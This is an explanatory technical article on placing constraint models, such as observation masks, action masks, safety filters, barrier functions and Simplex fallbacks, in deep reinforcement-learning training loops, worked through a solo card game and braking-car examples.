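# Where to put constraint guidance in a deep reinforcement-learning training loop

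## The training loop and the places a constraint can enter it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns a task by trial and error. Everything the agent acts on is its environment. The agent tries an action and receives a numerical reward, and a learning algorithm makes the actions that led to high rewards more frequent. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the actions.

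An untrained agent acts more or less at random, so it will break a rule many times before it learns from the reward not to. Spieker (2021) points out in *Constraint-Guided Reinforcement Learning* that even a fully trained agent is not guaranteed to behave safely. One remedy is a constraint model, an external program or set of formulas that specifies which states or actions are allowed. Someone who understands the task usually writes it by hand. The places in the training process where the model can intervene are called integration points, and the choice between them affects how much the agent can explore, how reliably it follows the rule and how long it has to train.

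### A card game as the running example

Spieker tested several integration points on a solo version of *The Game*, Benndorf's card game from 2015. It has 98 cards, numbered 2 to 99, and four piles. Two piles ascend from 1, so each new card must be higher than the one on top. The other two descend from 100, so each new card must be lower. Its rule sheet allows one exception, the "backwards trick": a card may go the wrong way if it differs from the top card by exactly 10. For example, a player may put 32 on an ascending pile that shows 42. The solo player holds eight cards and, in Spieker's version, refills the hand after playing two. The game ends when all the cards have been played or no legal move remains.

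Suppose that late in a game, with no cards left to draw, the ascending piles show 70 and 80, the descending piles show 40 and 30, and the hand holds 55 and 75. Card 55 is too low for both ascending piles and too high for both descending ones. It differs from the four top cards by 15, 25, 15 and 25, so the backwards trick does not help. The only legal move is to play 75 on the pile that shows 70, and the game then ends with 97 cards played.

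### One turn of the loop

A turn begins with an observation, the data that the agent receives about its environment. In Spieker's card game, this is a list of twelve numbers: the four top cards and the eight places in the hand, with −1 for an empty place. The state is the full condition of the environment, and an observation may cover only part of it. For instance, the order of the draw pile in mid-game is part of the state, but no player sees it. Formulas often use the symbol $s$ for both. Santana (2025) does this too in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, and adds that the information missing from an observation can reduce performance.

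The policy turns the observation into an action. It is a function $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ that gives the probability of each action $a$ in state $s$, where $\theta$ is the neural network's adjustable weights. Spieker's network has 32 outputs, one for every pairing of a place in the hand with a pile. During training the agent explores by drawing its action at random according to these probabilities. In the position above, 24 of the 32 outputs correspond to empty places in the hand, four to playing 55, and three to playing 75 where it does not fit. An untrained network with evenly spread probabilities would choose the only legal move one time in 32.

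The environment then processes the action and returns a reward and the next state. Spieker's agent receives 0.1 for a valid move and −0.1 for an invalid one. When the game ends, it receives a reward equal to the number of cards played. The training program stores the state, action, reward and next state as a transition $(s_t, a_t, r_{t+1}, s_{t+1})$. After enough transitions, the learning algorithm updates $\theta$, and the loop continues with a slightly different policy. Updates run on a slower time scale than actions, as Murphy (2024) describes in *Reinforcement Learning*.

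The quantity to maximise is the discounted return, the sum of all later rewards with distant ones counting for less:

$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. In Murphy's example, $\gamma = 0.99$, so a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. This gives the agent a mild incentive to reach rewards sooner.

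### How the update uses the stored steps

Many algorithms train a second network beside the policy. This is the critic, which estimates the value $V(s)$, the return to expect from state $s$ onwards. Comparing the critic's estimate with what actually followed gives the advantage, a measure of how much better or worse an action turned out than expected. In its simplest form, over a single step, it is

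$$\hat{A}_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

A positive advantage makes the action more probable in that state, and a negative one makes it less probable.

The standard example is proximal policy optimization, or PPO, which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. It is the algorithm in all of Spieker's experiments, and *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) still lists it among the most used. PPO runs the current policy for a fixed number of steps, makes several passes of small weight changes over that batch, and then collects a new one. Its central quantity is the ratio between the new and the old probability of the stored action:

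$$\rho_t = \pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid s_t) \,/\, \pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t),$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that collected the batch and $\pi_{\text{new}}$ the one under adjustment.

PPO maximises the average of $\min(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t)$, where "clip" keeps the ratio $\rho_t$ between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, raising a good action's probability beyond 1.2 times its old value does not increase the objective further. This keeps one batch from changing the policy too much. On seven simulated robot tasks, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average score of 0.82 with this setting and −0.39 with no limit.

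The ratio assumes that the policy chose the stored action $a_t$. If an outside component enforces a constraint by replacing the action before execution, the transition can store either the action the policy chose or the action the environment received, but not both, and the update depends on which one is stored.

How much this matters depends on the type of algorithm. PPO is on-policy because it learns from data that the policy being trained has just produced. Off-policy algorithms, such as deep Q-networks, can also learn from the actions of a different policy. They store past transitions in a replay buffer, which *Sample-Efficient Diffusion-based Reinforcement Learning with Critic Guidance* (2026) describes as a standard part of the off-policy setting, and can use each transition many times. Actions from outside the policy are therefore normal input for an off-policy learner, but Krasowski,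 Thumm and colleagues (2022) warn in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* that they may cause problems for an on-policy one.

### The two forms of a constraint model

In its satisfaction form, a constraint model checks a state or an action and returns yes or no. Krasowski and colleagues write the check on actions as a function $\varphi(s, a)$ that equals 1 if the action is verifiably safe in that state and 0 otherwise. For the card game the whole model fits in two lines. If $c$ is the card and $t$ the top of the pile, the move is valid when

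- on an ascending pile, $c > t$ or $c = t - 10$;
- on a descending pile, $c < t$ or $c = t + 10$.

Two cards and four piles make eight pairings, and only placing 75 on 70 passes the check. This kind of check detects a bad move but doesn't supply a better one. To guide the agent, it must either have a default action to fall back on or run once for every action to produce a list of allowed ones.

The optimisation form goes further and finds the smallest change that makes the state or action allowed. For actions, it solves

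$$\tilde{a} = \arg\min_{\hat{a}}\ \text{dist}(a, \hat{a}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \varphi(s, \hat{a}) = 1,$$

where $a$ is the agent's choice and $\tilde{a}$ the allowed action nearest to it. If a vehicle may steer by at most 20 degrees and the agent chooses 25, the answer is 20. Cards are harder. It is not obvious whether 75 on 80 is "closer" to 75 on 70 or to some other move, and Krasowski and colleagues note that for discrete actions a sensible distance may not exist. Spieker got round the problem with a rule of thumb: among the valid moves, take the one with the smallest gap between card and pile. That is decent card play, but it ignores what the agent was trying to do.

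A builder can write either form in a constraint-solving language or directly in the program's own code. According to Spieker, a solver guarantees correct answers as long as the constraint model is correct, but it adds software to maintain. Ordinary code avoids that dependency but makes mistakes more likely. Either way, the check above covers only the current move. Many tasks need a check that looks ahead to keep the agent in the recoverable region, where it can still go on obeying the rule.

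### The map of integration points

Spieker grouped the possible connections into three interfaces. Observations and rewards reach the agent through the environment-agent interface. The policy selects an action at the internal agent-environment interface, inside the agent, and the action leaves through the external one. A slightly finer division helps builders, because Spieker's formal definition of the environment-agent interface covers only changes to the state, not rewards, and the update has no interface of its own. Counting rewards and the update separately gives five integration points: observations, rewards, action selection, the outgoing action and the update.

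| Integration point | What the constraint model changes | Access to the agent's internals | With 55 and 75 in hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | The data that the policy receives | Not needed | The place of card 55 shows −1, as if it were empty |
| Action after choice | The action on its way to the environment | Not needed | The agent picks 75 on 80; the environment receives 75 on 70 |
| Action before choice | The set of actions the policy can draw from | Needed: the action probabilities | Of 32 actions, only 75 on 70 remains |
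| Reward | The number that follows the action | Not needed | 75 on 80 brings −0.1, 75 on 70 brings 0.1 |
| Update | The stored transition or the quantity to maximise | Needed: the training code | After the swap, the transition holds 75 on 70 as the agent's action |

A filter, also called a shield or safeguard, corrects an action after the agent chooses it. Each correction is called an override, and the arrangement is known as post-shielding. An action mask removes forbidden actions before the choice, which is known as pre-shielding. Pranger and Könighofer (2026) explain in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* that a mask requires a learning algorithm that accepts one, while a filter works with any algorithm but its corrections can bias what the agent learns. The mask's requirement is a minor limitation for common algorithms, since PPO and deep Q-learning both have masked versions,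 as Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) observe in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. It is a greater limitation when the agent is a finished product whose code the builder cannot access.

To the learner, a filter outside the agent is part of the environment, where some actions have the same effect as others. Könighofer and colleagues conclude that, as long as the filter's corrections stay fixed over time, the filter and environment together still form an ordinary learning problem, and an algorithm that converges without the filter also converges with it. A builder can instead treat the filter as part of the policy, in which case the policy update has to account for the filter's corrections. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) compares the two arrangements.

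A builder can combine several of these points. For example, a filter can correct the action, the reward can fall by a fixed amount for each override, and the update can use the corrected action. Outside knowledge can also enter at places not listed in the table. The Lamarr Institute's *Guided Reinforcement Learning* includes the simulator and the order in which an agent trains on its tasks. These shape what the agent learns in general, but they do not apply a written rule at each step.

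### Three yardsticks

Exploration freedom is how much of the allowed behaviour the agent can still try during training. In the card position, a mask doesn't reduce this freedom because there is only one legal move. In mid-game, with a dozen legal moves, a filter that always substitutes the same fallback makes the agent practise that move far more than the others. Freedom also shrinks when the check is stricter than the rule. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish the set of safe actions from the smaller set that the check can verify as safe. The agent can't try the safe actions that the check fails to verify, and excluding them doesn't improve safety. In the card game the check is exact, so the two sets are the same.

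Reliability is how likely the agent is to obey the constraint, both during training and in use. Krasowski and colleagues sort methods into three grades: soft constraints, which discourage violations without ruling them out; probabilistic guarantees, which limit their probability; and hard guarantees, which rule them out. Even a hard guarantee holds only if the constraint model describes the environment correctly. Violations should be counted separately from reward, because an agent can earn a good reward while often violating the constraint. Pranger and Könighofer trained an agent to cross slippery ground beside lava, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for falling into the lava. Without a constraint model, the agent's reward settled at a reasonable level, but the agent kept falling into the lava throughout training.

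Sample efficiency is how few environment steps the agent needs to reach a given performance. A constraint solver that runs at every step can reduce the number of steps needed but still make training take longer. Sample efficiency also differs from final performance. Schulman and colleagues compared PPO with ACER, an off-policy method, and a simpler on-policy method on 49 Atari games. PPO won 30 games and ACER 18 on average reward over all of training, which favours fast learners, but ACER won 28 and PPO 19 on average reward over the last 100 episodes.

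A stricter rule can make an agent more reliable without slowing its learning or reducing its reward. Könighofer and colleagues trained a simulated drone to deliver a package past buildings in gusty wind, with shields that capped the risk of a crash within 20 steps at 0, 3 or 5 per cent. Violations fell as the cap tightened. The agents with a cap of 3 or 5 per cent learned faster and earned more reward than the agent with no shield. They also earned more than the agent with a cap of 0 per cent, which had to take a longer route.

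## Setting the permitted region and the rule for stepping in

In the card game, checking the current move is enough. A legal move never forces an illegal one, because the game ends when no legal move is left. Machines with momentum need more. A car that drives towards a wall at $v = 10$ m/s and can brake at $a = 5$ m/s² needs

$$\frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{10^2}{2 \cdot 5} = 10 \text{ m}$$

to stop. Suppose the only rule is not to touch the wall. A car 8 m away has broken no rule, yet nothing can save it: with the brakes fully on, it hits the wall at about 4.5 m/s. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) describes this as the basic problem of safety-critical control. An action can look harmless now and still lead to a state in which failure is unavoidable.

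### The permitted region and the recoverable region

The permitted region contains every state and action that obeys the written rule. For the car, that means any position short of the wall, at any speed. The recoverable region is the part of the permitted region from which some sequence of actions keeps the agent obeying the rule from then on. The car is in this region as long as its distance to the wall is at least $v^2/(2a)$, so at 8 m it may drive no faster than 8.9 m/s. Such a region is called a controlled-invariant safe set because suitable actions can keep the system in it forever.

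Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, write the largest such set as $\Omega^*$ and define the safe actions in a state as

$$\mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s) = \{a : \text{every possible next state lies in } \Omega^*\}.$$

The word "every" matters when the environment is partly random. An action with a 1 per cent chance of starting a skid that ends at the wall is not in the set, even if it usually turns out well.

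A filter applies this definition through the safety function $\varphi(s, a)$, which equals 1 if the action is verifiably safe and 0 otherwise. In the card game, $\varphi$ only had to compare two cards, but for the car it has to check future states. There, $\varphi(s, a) = 1$ if every possible next state obeys the rule and offers at least one action that passes the same test. Krasowski and colleagues show by induction that an agent that starts in a state with a verified action, and takes only verified actions, always has another one available until the episode ends.

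Suppose the check runs every 0.1 s and the car, at 10 m/s, is 11.2 m from the wall. Coasting for one step leaves 10.2 m, and the car needs 10 m to stop, so $\varphi = 1$. Accelerating at 3 m/s² leaves slightly less than 10.2 m and raises the speed to 10.3 m/s, at which the car needs 10.6 m to stop, so $\varphi = 0$. If the car coasts, it is 10.2 m from the wall at the next step. Coasting again would fail the test, so the car has to brake at about 4 m/s² or harder.

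There are two common ways to compute $\varphi$. The builder can work out the recoverable region before training, so the filter only has to check whether the next state lies inside it. Alternatively, the filter can simulate the proposed action followed by a fallback controller, which is a known emergency manoeuvre such as full braking. The action passes if the simulation obeys the rule throughout and ends in a state where the system can remain safely, such as standing still.

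Simulating a fallback finds only the states from which that fallback works. A fallback that brakes at 2.5 m/s² needs 20 m to stop from 10 m/s, so the filter would treat a car 15 m from an obstacle as unable to stop in time, although harder braking would save it. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, reviewed three filters of this type and found that in all of them a poor fallback shrinks the region in which the agent may act.

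### Where the constraint model comes from

The simplest source for the permitted region is a person who knows the task. Spieker recommends starting from a risk and safety analysis and writing down only the essential boundaries, leaving the agent free inside them. The braking formula is an example. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, use it for a ground rover whose fallback is maximum braking, and list three ways to turn such a region into a test of actions. The filter can simulate one step, if the environment is deterministic. It can compute all the states reachable within one step. Or the builder can shrink the region by the most the state can change in one step, and have the fallback take over whenever the rover is outside the smaller region. This last option needs the least computing at run time, but it ignores which action the agent proposed.

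When nobody can specify the permitted region directly, reachability analysis can compute it from the equations of motion. The Hamilton-Jacobi version handles regions of any shape and allows for bounded disturbances such as wind, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of state variables. A grid with 100 points per variable has ten thousand points for two variables and a trillion for six. Krasowski and colleagues put the practical limit at four variables, and Oh and colleagues put it at six. Set-based reachability analysis instead encloses the reachable states in simple geometric shapes. For most of these shapes, the computation grows only polynomially, but the method cannot represent every region.

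Some rules concern the order of events, for example "after a red light, do not enter the crossing until the light is green". Linear temporal logic can express them because it adds operators such as "next", "until" and "always" to "and" and "not". Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, introduced a way to generate a filter automatically from such a formula. According to *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the method divides the variables into those that the environment sets, such as the light, and those that the agent sets, such as whether to enter. It then constructs a filter whose outputs satisfy the formula whatever the environment does. The rule is easy to read and the filter needs no hand-written code, but Krasowski and colleagues note that the construction takes time exponential in the number of discrete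 states. The method therefore suits small problems, or large ones that the builder can first reduce to a few states.

Model predictive control does most of its computation while the agent is running. At each step it searches for a sequence of actions that obeys the constraints and ends in a known safe set. If a search fails, the filter continues with the plan from the previous step. Searching at each step avoids computing the whole permitted region in advance. But when obstacles move, the safe set at the end of the plan may change over time, and Krasowski and colleagues knew of no straightforward way to keep the safety guarantee in that case.

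All these methods need a model of how the environment behaves. Without one, a neural network can learn the constraints from experience. In *Constrained Exploration and Recovery from Experience Shaping*, Pham, De Magistris and colleagues (2018) trained a network that takes the state and returns linear limits on the action. Its training examples are state-action pairs. A pair is negative if failure is inevitable afterwards, even if the crash comes later, as when a vehicle still accelerates after passing its minimum braking distance. It is positive if the agent can still recover. The training objective penalises limits that exclude positive examples or allow negative ones. Many pairs are not clearly positive or negative, and a separate reinforcement-learning process sorts these by a heuristic.

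On collision-avoidance tasks, agents trained with these learned limits earned higher rewards in fewer iterations. But the limits carry no guarantee, because the network can misjudge situations missing from its examples. It also needs negative examples, which usually come from real or simulated failures.

### Regions that are too narrow or too wide

The two errors have different consequences. If the builder assumes the car brakes at 4 m/s² when it really brakes at 5, the filter requires a stopping distance of 12.5 m at 10 m/s instead of 10 m. The car never crashes, but it cannot use the last 2.5 m. More training does not help, because the agent collects no data from states it cannot enter. If the best route to the goal runs through those states, the agent will never find it.

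If the builder assumes 6 m/s², the filter doesn't brake until the wall is 8.3 m away, and the car hits it at about 4 m/s despite braking as hard as possible. A region that is too wide includes states from which the agent can no longer avoid a crash, and the filter keeps accepting actions until the agent is in one of them. Delays have the same effect. *Physical AI* (2026) lists enough lead time for sensing and switching among the conditions for a safe takeover. With a total delay of 0.2 s, the car travels another 2 m before the brakes act, so the region has to start at 12 m.

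Learned regions tend to be too wide in places, and Oh and colleagues measured the effect. They trained a simulated wheeled robot on two tasks with walls and obstacles, in an environment with more than 40 observation variables, far too many for exact reachability analysis. A neural network learned both a fallback controller and an estimate of which states are safe. A filter that relied on the estimate alone allowed some violations, though fewer than occurred with either of two methods that had no filter. A second filter simulated the same fallback before accepting an action, to check that the robot could stop. It had no violations in five training runs on each task. So a learned fallback can support a hard guarantee if the filter verifies every decision, but this requires a simulator that matches the environment.

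### Stepping in after a breach

After setting the permitted region, the builder has to decide when the filter takes over. Spieker describes an agent that acts freely within the constraints and receives guidance once it leaves them. This works well in the card game because the check catches an illegal move before anyone plays it. If the same rule were applied literally to a car's position, the filter would brake only after the car had crashed.

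Waiting for a breach before stepping in makes sense only if the breach is harmless and reversible, as when a room becomes a degree too warm. Waiting lets the agent explore freely and learn what lies beyond the limit. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) includes recovery from a breach as a design goal. If the system starts outside the safe set but inside a second, larger one, the filter steers it back. The return is asymptotic, so there is no fixed time by which it must be complete.

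Recovery policies sound like another case of repair after a breach, but they usually act earlier. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, trained one policy for the task and a second, the recovery policy, only to reduce risk. A safety critic estimates the risk of each proposed action:

$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s_t, a_t) = c_t + (1 - c_t)\,\gamma_{\text{risk}}\,\mathbb{E}\left[Q_{\text{risk}}(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1})\right].$$

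Here $c_t$ is 1 if the state breaks the rule and 0 otherwise, $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ is a discount factor, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over what may happen next. The recovery policy takes over when the estimate exceeds a threshold $\varepsilon_{\text{risk}}$. For example, with $\gamma_{\text{risk}} = 0.8$, a collision that is certain to happen in five steps has a risk of $0.8^5 = 0.33$, and one that is certain to happen in six has a risk of 0.26. A threshold of 0.3 therefore gives five steps of warning, which is too few for a machine that needs eight steps to stop.

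In these experiments a violation ended the episode, so there was nothing to repair afterwards. The critic first learned from violations that the researchers had staged, for example by steering the agent into the nearest obstacle. Performance dropped sharply without this preparation, while switching off the critic's further updates during training did less harm. On a task in which a robot arm had to pull out one block without toppling the others, preparing the critic with 1,000 recorded steps worked well, compared with the 20,000 used in the main experiments.

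Thananjeyan and colleagues scored each method by its ratio of successes to violations. Recovery RL's ratio was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method in six simulated tasks, and three times as high on a physical surgical robot. The five other methods all put safety into the reward or the training objective. Recovery RL still caused violations, and in most tasks the recovery policy was already in control when they happened. The critic had detected the danger in those cases, but either it did so too late or the recovery policy was too weak to prevent the violation. A lower threshold would trigger the recovery policy earlier, but it would also interrupt the task policy more often.

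### Stepping in at the edge of the recoverable region

A stricter rule overrides an action if and only if the next state could lie outside the recoverable region, which must be known. Oh and colleagues call a filter that follows this rule "perfect" or "least restrictive", and prove that training with one does not reduce final performance. The agent can try everything that is recoverable, so it explores as freely as a hard guarantee allows.

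In practice, a filter often has only a fallback controller to rely on, so the way it tests that controller matters. Model predictive shielding tests whether the fallback could still take over after one more step. A method called gatekeeper tests a range of later moments, and accepts the agent's plan if, for at least one of them, the path is safe up to that moment and the fallback works from there. Both methods guarantee safety under the same assumptions. Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper accepts every state that model predictive shielding accepts, and it can accept others.

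One comparison of model predictive shielding and gatekeeper used a simulated hallway. An obstacle as wide as the hallway passes through repeatedly at 3 m/s, and the robot, whose top speed is 1.5 m/s, can shelter in a pocket at the side. The fallback is to drive to the pocket and wait. Under model predictive shielding, the robot went back to the pocket every time the obstacle approached. Its own controller was active on 55.3 per cent of steps, and it never reached the goal. Under gatekeeper, the robot sheltered once and then left, because the filter had found a later moment at which the fallback would work. Its own controller was active on 87.5 per cent of steps, and it reached the goal.

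The experiment shows that a filter can be perfectly safe and still make a task impossible. But it used fixed, hand-designed controllers, and gatekeeper can look further ahead only because it predicts what the controller will do. An agent in training draws its actions at random and may leave the predicted path at the first step. The filter would then have to test the action the agent drew and repeat the search at every step.

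### Stepping in gradually with a barrier function

At the edge of the region, the filter's correction can be abrupt. A control barrier function avoids this by slowing the approach in advance. It is a function $h(s)$ that is positive inside the region, zero at its edge and negative outside. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, use the condition

$$\dot{h} \ge -\alpha h,$$

where $\dot{h}$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\alpha$ is a positive number that the builder chooses. Far from the edge, $h$ is large and may fall quickly. Close to the edge it may fall only slowly, and at the edge it may not fall at all. The filter replaces any action that breaks the condition with the nearest one that satisfies it.

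For example, a robot that sets its own velocity and can stop instantly is 2 m from a wall, and $h$ is its distance from the wall. If the robot approaches at speed $v$, then $h$ falls at rate $v$, so the condition becomes $v \le \alpha h$. With $\alpha = 1$, the robot may approach at up to 2 m/s, and the filter cuts a proposed 3 m/s to 2 m/s. With $\alpha = 5$, the limit is 10 m/s, and the filter leaves 3 m/s unchanged.

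A training program works in discrete steps of length $\Delta t$, so it needs the condition in the form

$$h(s_{t+1}) \ge \rho\, h(s_t), \qquad \rho = 1 - \alpha\,\Delta t.$$

With steps of 0.1 s, $\alpha = 1$ gives $\rho = 0.9$, so a robot 2 m from the wall must still be at least 1.8 m away after the next step. Setting $\rho = 0$ gives the edge rule, which only requires that the robot is not past the wall after the step. This rule allows a speed of 3 m/s, since the robot would still be 1.7 m away.

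| Distance to the wall | Top approach speed, $\alpha = 1$ | Top approach speed, $\alpha = 5$ | Top approach speed, edge rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 3 m/s | 15 m/s | 30 m/s |
| 2 m | 2 m/s | 10 m/s | 20 m/s |
| 0.6 m | 0.6 m/s | 3 m/s | 6 m/s |
| 0.3 m | 0.3 m/s | 1.5 m/s | 3 m/s |

A robot commanded to travel at 3 m/s therefore starts to slow down 3 m from the wall with $\alpha = 1$, 0.6 m from it with $\alpha = 5$ and 0.3 m from it under the edge rule. All three keep the robot off the wall, but the later it slows down, the more recoverable behaviour the agent can try.

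Guidance "only once the agent leaves" is thus one design choice among several, and a barrier is another. A barrier overrides actions that break no rule and from which the agent could easily recover, but its corrections are smaller and it leaves some margin for delays and modelling errors. It can override the agent often. In Kim and colleagues' hallway, a barrier built from the same fallback left the robot's own controller unchanged on only 28.8 per cent of steps, and the robot did not reach the goal. In a simulated highway test where the car's own lane was clear, the barrier left the controller unchanged on 60.8 per cent of steps, against 100 per cent for gatekeeper, although the car reached its goal under both.

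A barrier does not remove the need for a recoverable region. For the car, distance alone is not a valid $h$, because the brakes change the speed only gradually. A suitable choice is the spare distance after full braking, $h = d - v^2/(2 \cdot 5)$, where $d$ is the distance to the wall. The barrier condition then limits the acceleration to

$$a \le 5\left(\frac{\alpha h}{v} - 1\right).$$

At 10 m/s and 12 m from the wall, the car has 2 m to spare. It may coast if $\alpha = 5$, but must brake at 4 m/s² if $\alpha = 1$. Such a function is often hard to find for more complicated machines, and Krasowski and colleagues describe environments with moving obstacles as particularly difficult.

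The discrete form also holds only approximately if the filter computes its correction from the continuous form. Yang and colleagues show that $h$ can then fall below the intended curve by a small error, which vanishes as the steps get shorter. They consider steps of 0.01 s or less short enough, and physics simulators typically use steps of that length. The error is zero for a flat wall and a robot that sets its own velocity, but not for a round obstacle.

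A filter restricts the controller less if it is switched off in part of the permitted region. *Advanced safety filter based on SOS Control Barrier and Lyapunov Functions* (2024) defines an inner zone where the filter never acts and a transition zone between the inner zone and the region's edge. Widening the inner zone gives the controller more freedom, and widening the transition zone makes the corrections smoother. The design requires the original controller to stay in the inner zone, once there, without the filter's help. An agent that is still exploring will not meet this requirement, though a finished controller may.

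### Handing control back

A filter that corrects single actions returns control at the next step, but if a fallback takes over for longer, the builder also has to decide when the fallback should stop. This question comes from the Simplex architecture, an older design for combining an unverified controller with a verified one. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller (which may be a trained agent), a fallback controller with safety guarantees, and a decision module that switches between them. Phan and colleagues point out that in the traditional version, the fallback stays in control for good after the first switch. This is safe, but it ends the mission, and in training it would end the agent's exploration.

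Phan and colleagues used a neural network as the high-performance controller and added a way for it to regain control from the fallback. The fallback takes over when the network's action would take the system out of the recoverable region within one step. They propose two conditions for returning control. In the first, which they used for a pendulum and an artificial pancreas, the decision module simulates the network for a number of steps and returns control if the network would not trigger another switch in that time. The second, which they used for a rover, requires the state to be at least a set distance from the switching boundary.

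Both conditions are deliberately stricter than "the network's next action is safe". As long as no state satisfies the conditions for switching in both directions at once, the choice affects performance but not safety. Phan and colleagues found that the exact distance or number of steps made little difference in their experiments.

But the return condition has to suit the fallback. Full braking keeps the car's spare distance constant, so a car that starts to brake with 0.2 m to spare stops 0.2 m from the wall. If the return condition requires 2 m to spare, the car will stay there forever. The builder can solve this with a fallback that reverses after stopping or, if the agent has learned to back away by itself, with the simulation test.

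An unchanged network is also likely to repeat the mistake that triggered the switch, so Phan and colleagues kept training it while the fallback was in control. At each step the network proposed an action, a simulator calculated the next state, and the network received a large negative reward if the action would have taken the system out of the recoverable region. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) compares this method with training on the fallback's own actions, and favors using the fallback's actions because that needs no simulator.

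### Rapid switching at the edge

If the agent keeps heading for the edge, the filter repeatedly pushes it back and the system oscillates, which engineers call chattering. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig explain in *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters* (2023) that chattering can cause the violations the filter should prevent. The filter's guarantee depends on a bound on its model's error, and measurements of that error may not cover such fast changes of input. Chattering can occur even when the model is accurate, as it did in their simulations.

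They traced the problem to how the filter chooses its correction. A standard predictive filter makes the smallest possible change to the next action and ignores the changes it will have to make later. This lets the agent get very close to the edge, where it needs a large correction. Their version simulates the agent's policy several steps ahead and minimises the weighted sum of the corrections over those steps.

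In a test on a small drone, the controller tried to swing 1.5 m to each side, while the constraint allowed only 0.75 m. When the filter looked ahead ten steps instead of one, oscillation near the limit fell from 16.3 cm to 3.6 cm. The largest single correction and the overall size of the corrections each fell by about a third. But the filter intervened more often, on average at 194 of 497 steps (39 per cent) compared with 76 (15 per cent). Judging the filters by override rate alone would therefore favour the one-step version, even though it allowed more oscillation and made larger corrections.

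Looking further ahead also has practical drawbacks. In simulation, solving for ten steps took about 60 per cent more time than solving for one. The filter also needs access to the agent's policy to simulate it, so it can work with a trained network but not with a human pilot. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues also tried the simpler remedy of penalising every rapid change of input, but found that this altered safe fast movements too.

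Other remedies change what happens at the edge. Some filters respond there with the safest available action, such as full braking or full steering, which makes the motion jerky. *On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2023) gets smoother motion by choosing the safe action closest to the agent's proposal. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) replaces the sudden switch between two controllers with a weighted average of their outputs. *Scalable Safety-Preserving Robust Control Synthesis for Continuous-Time Linear Systems* (2013) also changes gradually from one controller to the other, so the system slows as it approaches the switching boundary and is far less likely to cross back and forth.

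The average of two safe actions can be unsafe. If the agent steers left around a tree and the fallback steers right, the average leads straight into the tree. A builder who blends controllers still has to run the safety function on the blended action.

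## Changing what the agent observes

The earliest point where a constraint model can act is the observation, before the agent chooses an action. The model can hide information that makes a forbidden option look attractive, or add information the agent needs to follow the constraint.

### Hiding parts of the observation

Spieker calls a component that hides information an observation mask. It receives the true observation $s_t$ and returns the altered observation

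$$s'_t = \arg\min_{s'}\ \text{diff}(s_t, s') \quad \text{subject to} \quad s' \text{ satisfies } C_{\text{Env}},$$

where $C_{\text{Env}}$ is the set of constraints on what the agent may see. The change should be small because the agent still acts in the real environment. A heavily altered observation can lead it to an action that does not suit the real state.

In the card position with 55 and 75 in hand, the constraint is that every visible card must fit at least one pile. The mask replaces 55 with −1, which marks an empty place, and leaves the other eleven numbers unchanged. This is the smallest change only if "diff" counts altered entries and the mask may only hide cards. If "diff" measured numerical distance, the mask could show 55 as 50, a card the player doesn't hold, because the backwards trick would allow 50 on the pile that shows 40.

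The mask can remove card 55, but it cannot show that card 75 fits only one pile, because the observation has one number per card and legality depends on both the card and the pile. Hiding 75 would conceal the only legal move, so the card stays visible and the agent must work out the right pile. All 32 outputs also remain available, so an untrained network is no more likely to find the legal move than it would be without the mask. The mask rarely changes the observation in mid-game, because few cards are unplayable on all four piles.

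Of Spieker's three designs, the observation mask did worst in the card game but best in the second task. In this task, an agent explores a grid of 32 by 32 tiles and has to collect 16 different items before it reaches the exit. It observes the tiles near it and a list of the items it holds. Collecting a second copy of any item loses the agent 1 point and ends the episode. Without a mask, the network has to learn to compare every item in view with the list. The mask makes this comparison and shows each duplicate as a wall, so the network only has to learn to approach items and ignore walls.

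The agent can still walk up to the disguised item and collect it. Spieker notes that the mask helps less at the start of training, when the agent has not yet learned to avoid walls.

### When different states look alike

Hiding can make two different states produce the same observation, which is known as state aliasing. *Global Coherence* (2026) proves exactly when this makes a rule impossible to follow. Let $\Omega(x)$ be the observation in state $x$, and $C(x)$ the set of valid actions there. A deterministic policy that receives only the observation can always act validly if and only if

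$$\bigcap_{x\,:\,\Omega(x) = y} C(x) \neq \emptyset \quad \text{for every observation } y.$$

The policy responds the same way each time it receives a given observation, so its response must be valid in every state that produces that observation. The grid-world mask meets this requirement because turning away is valid at both a real wall and an item disguised as one. A mask that hid the top cards of all four piles would not meet it, because no single move is legal for every combination of top cards.

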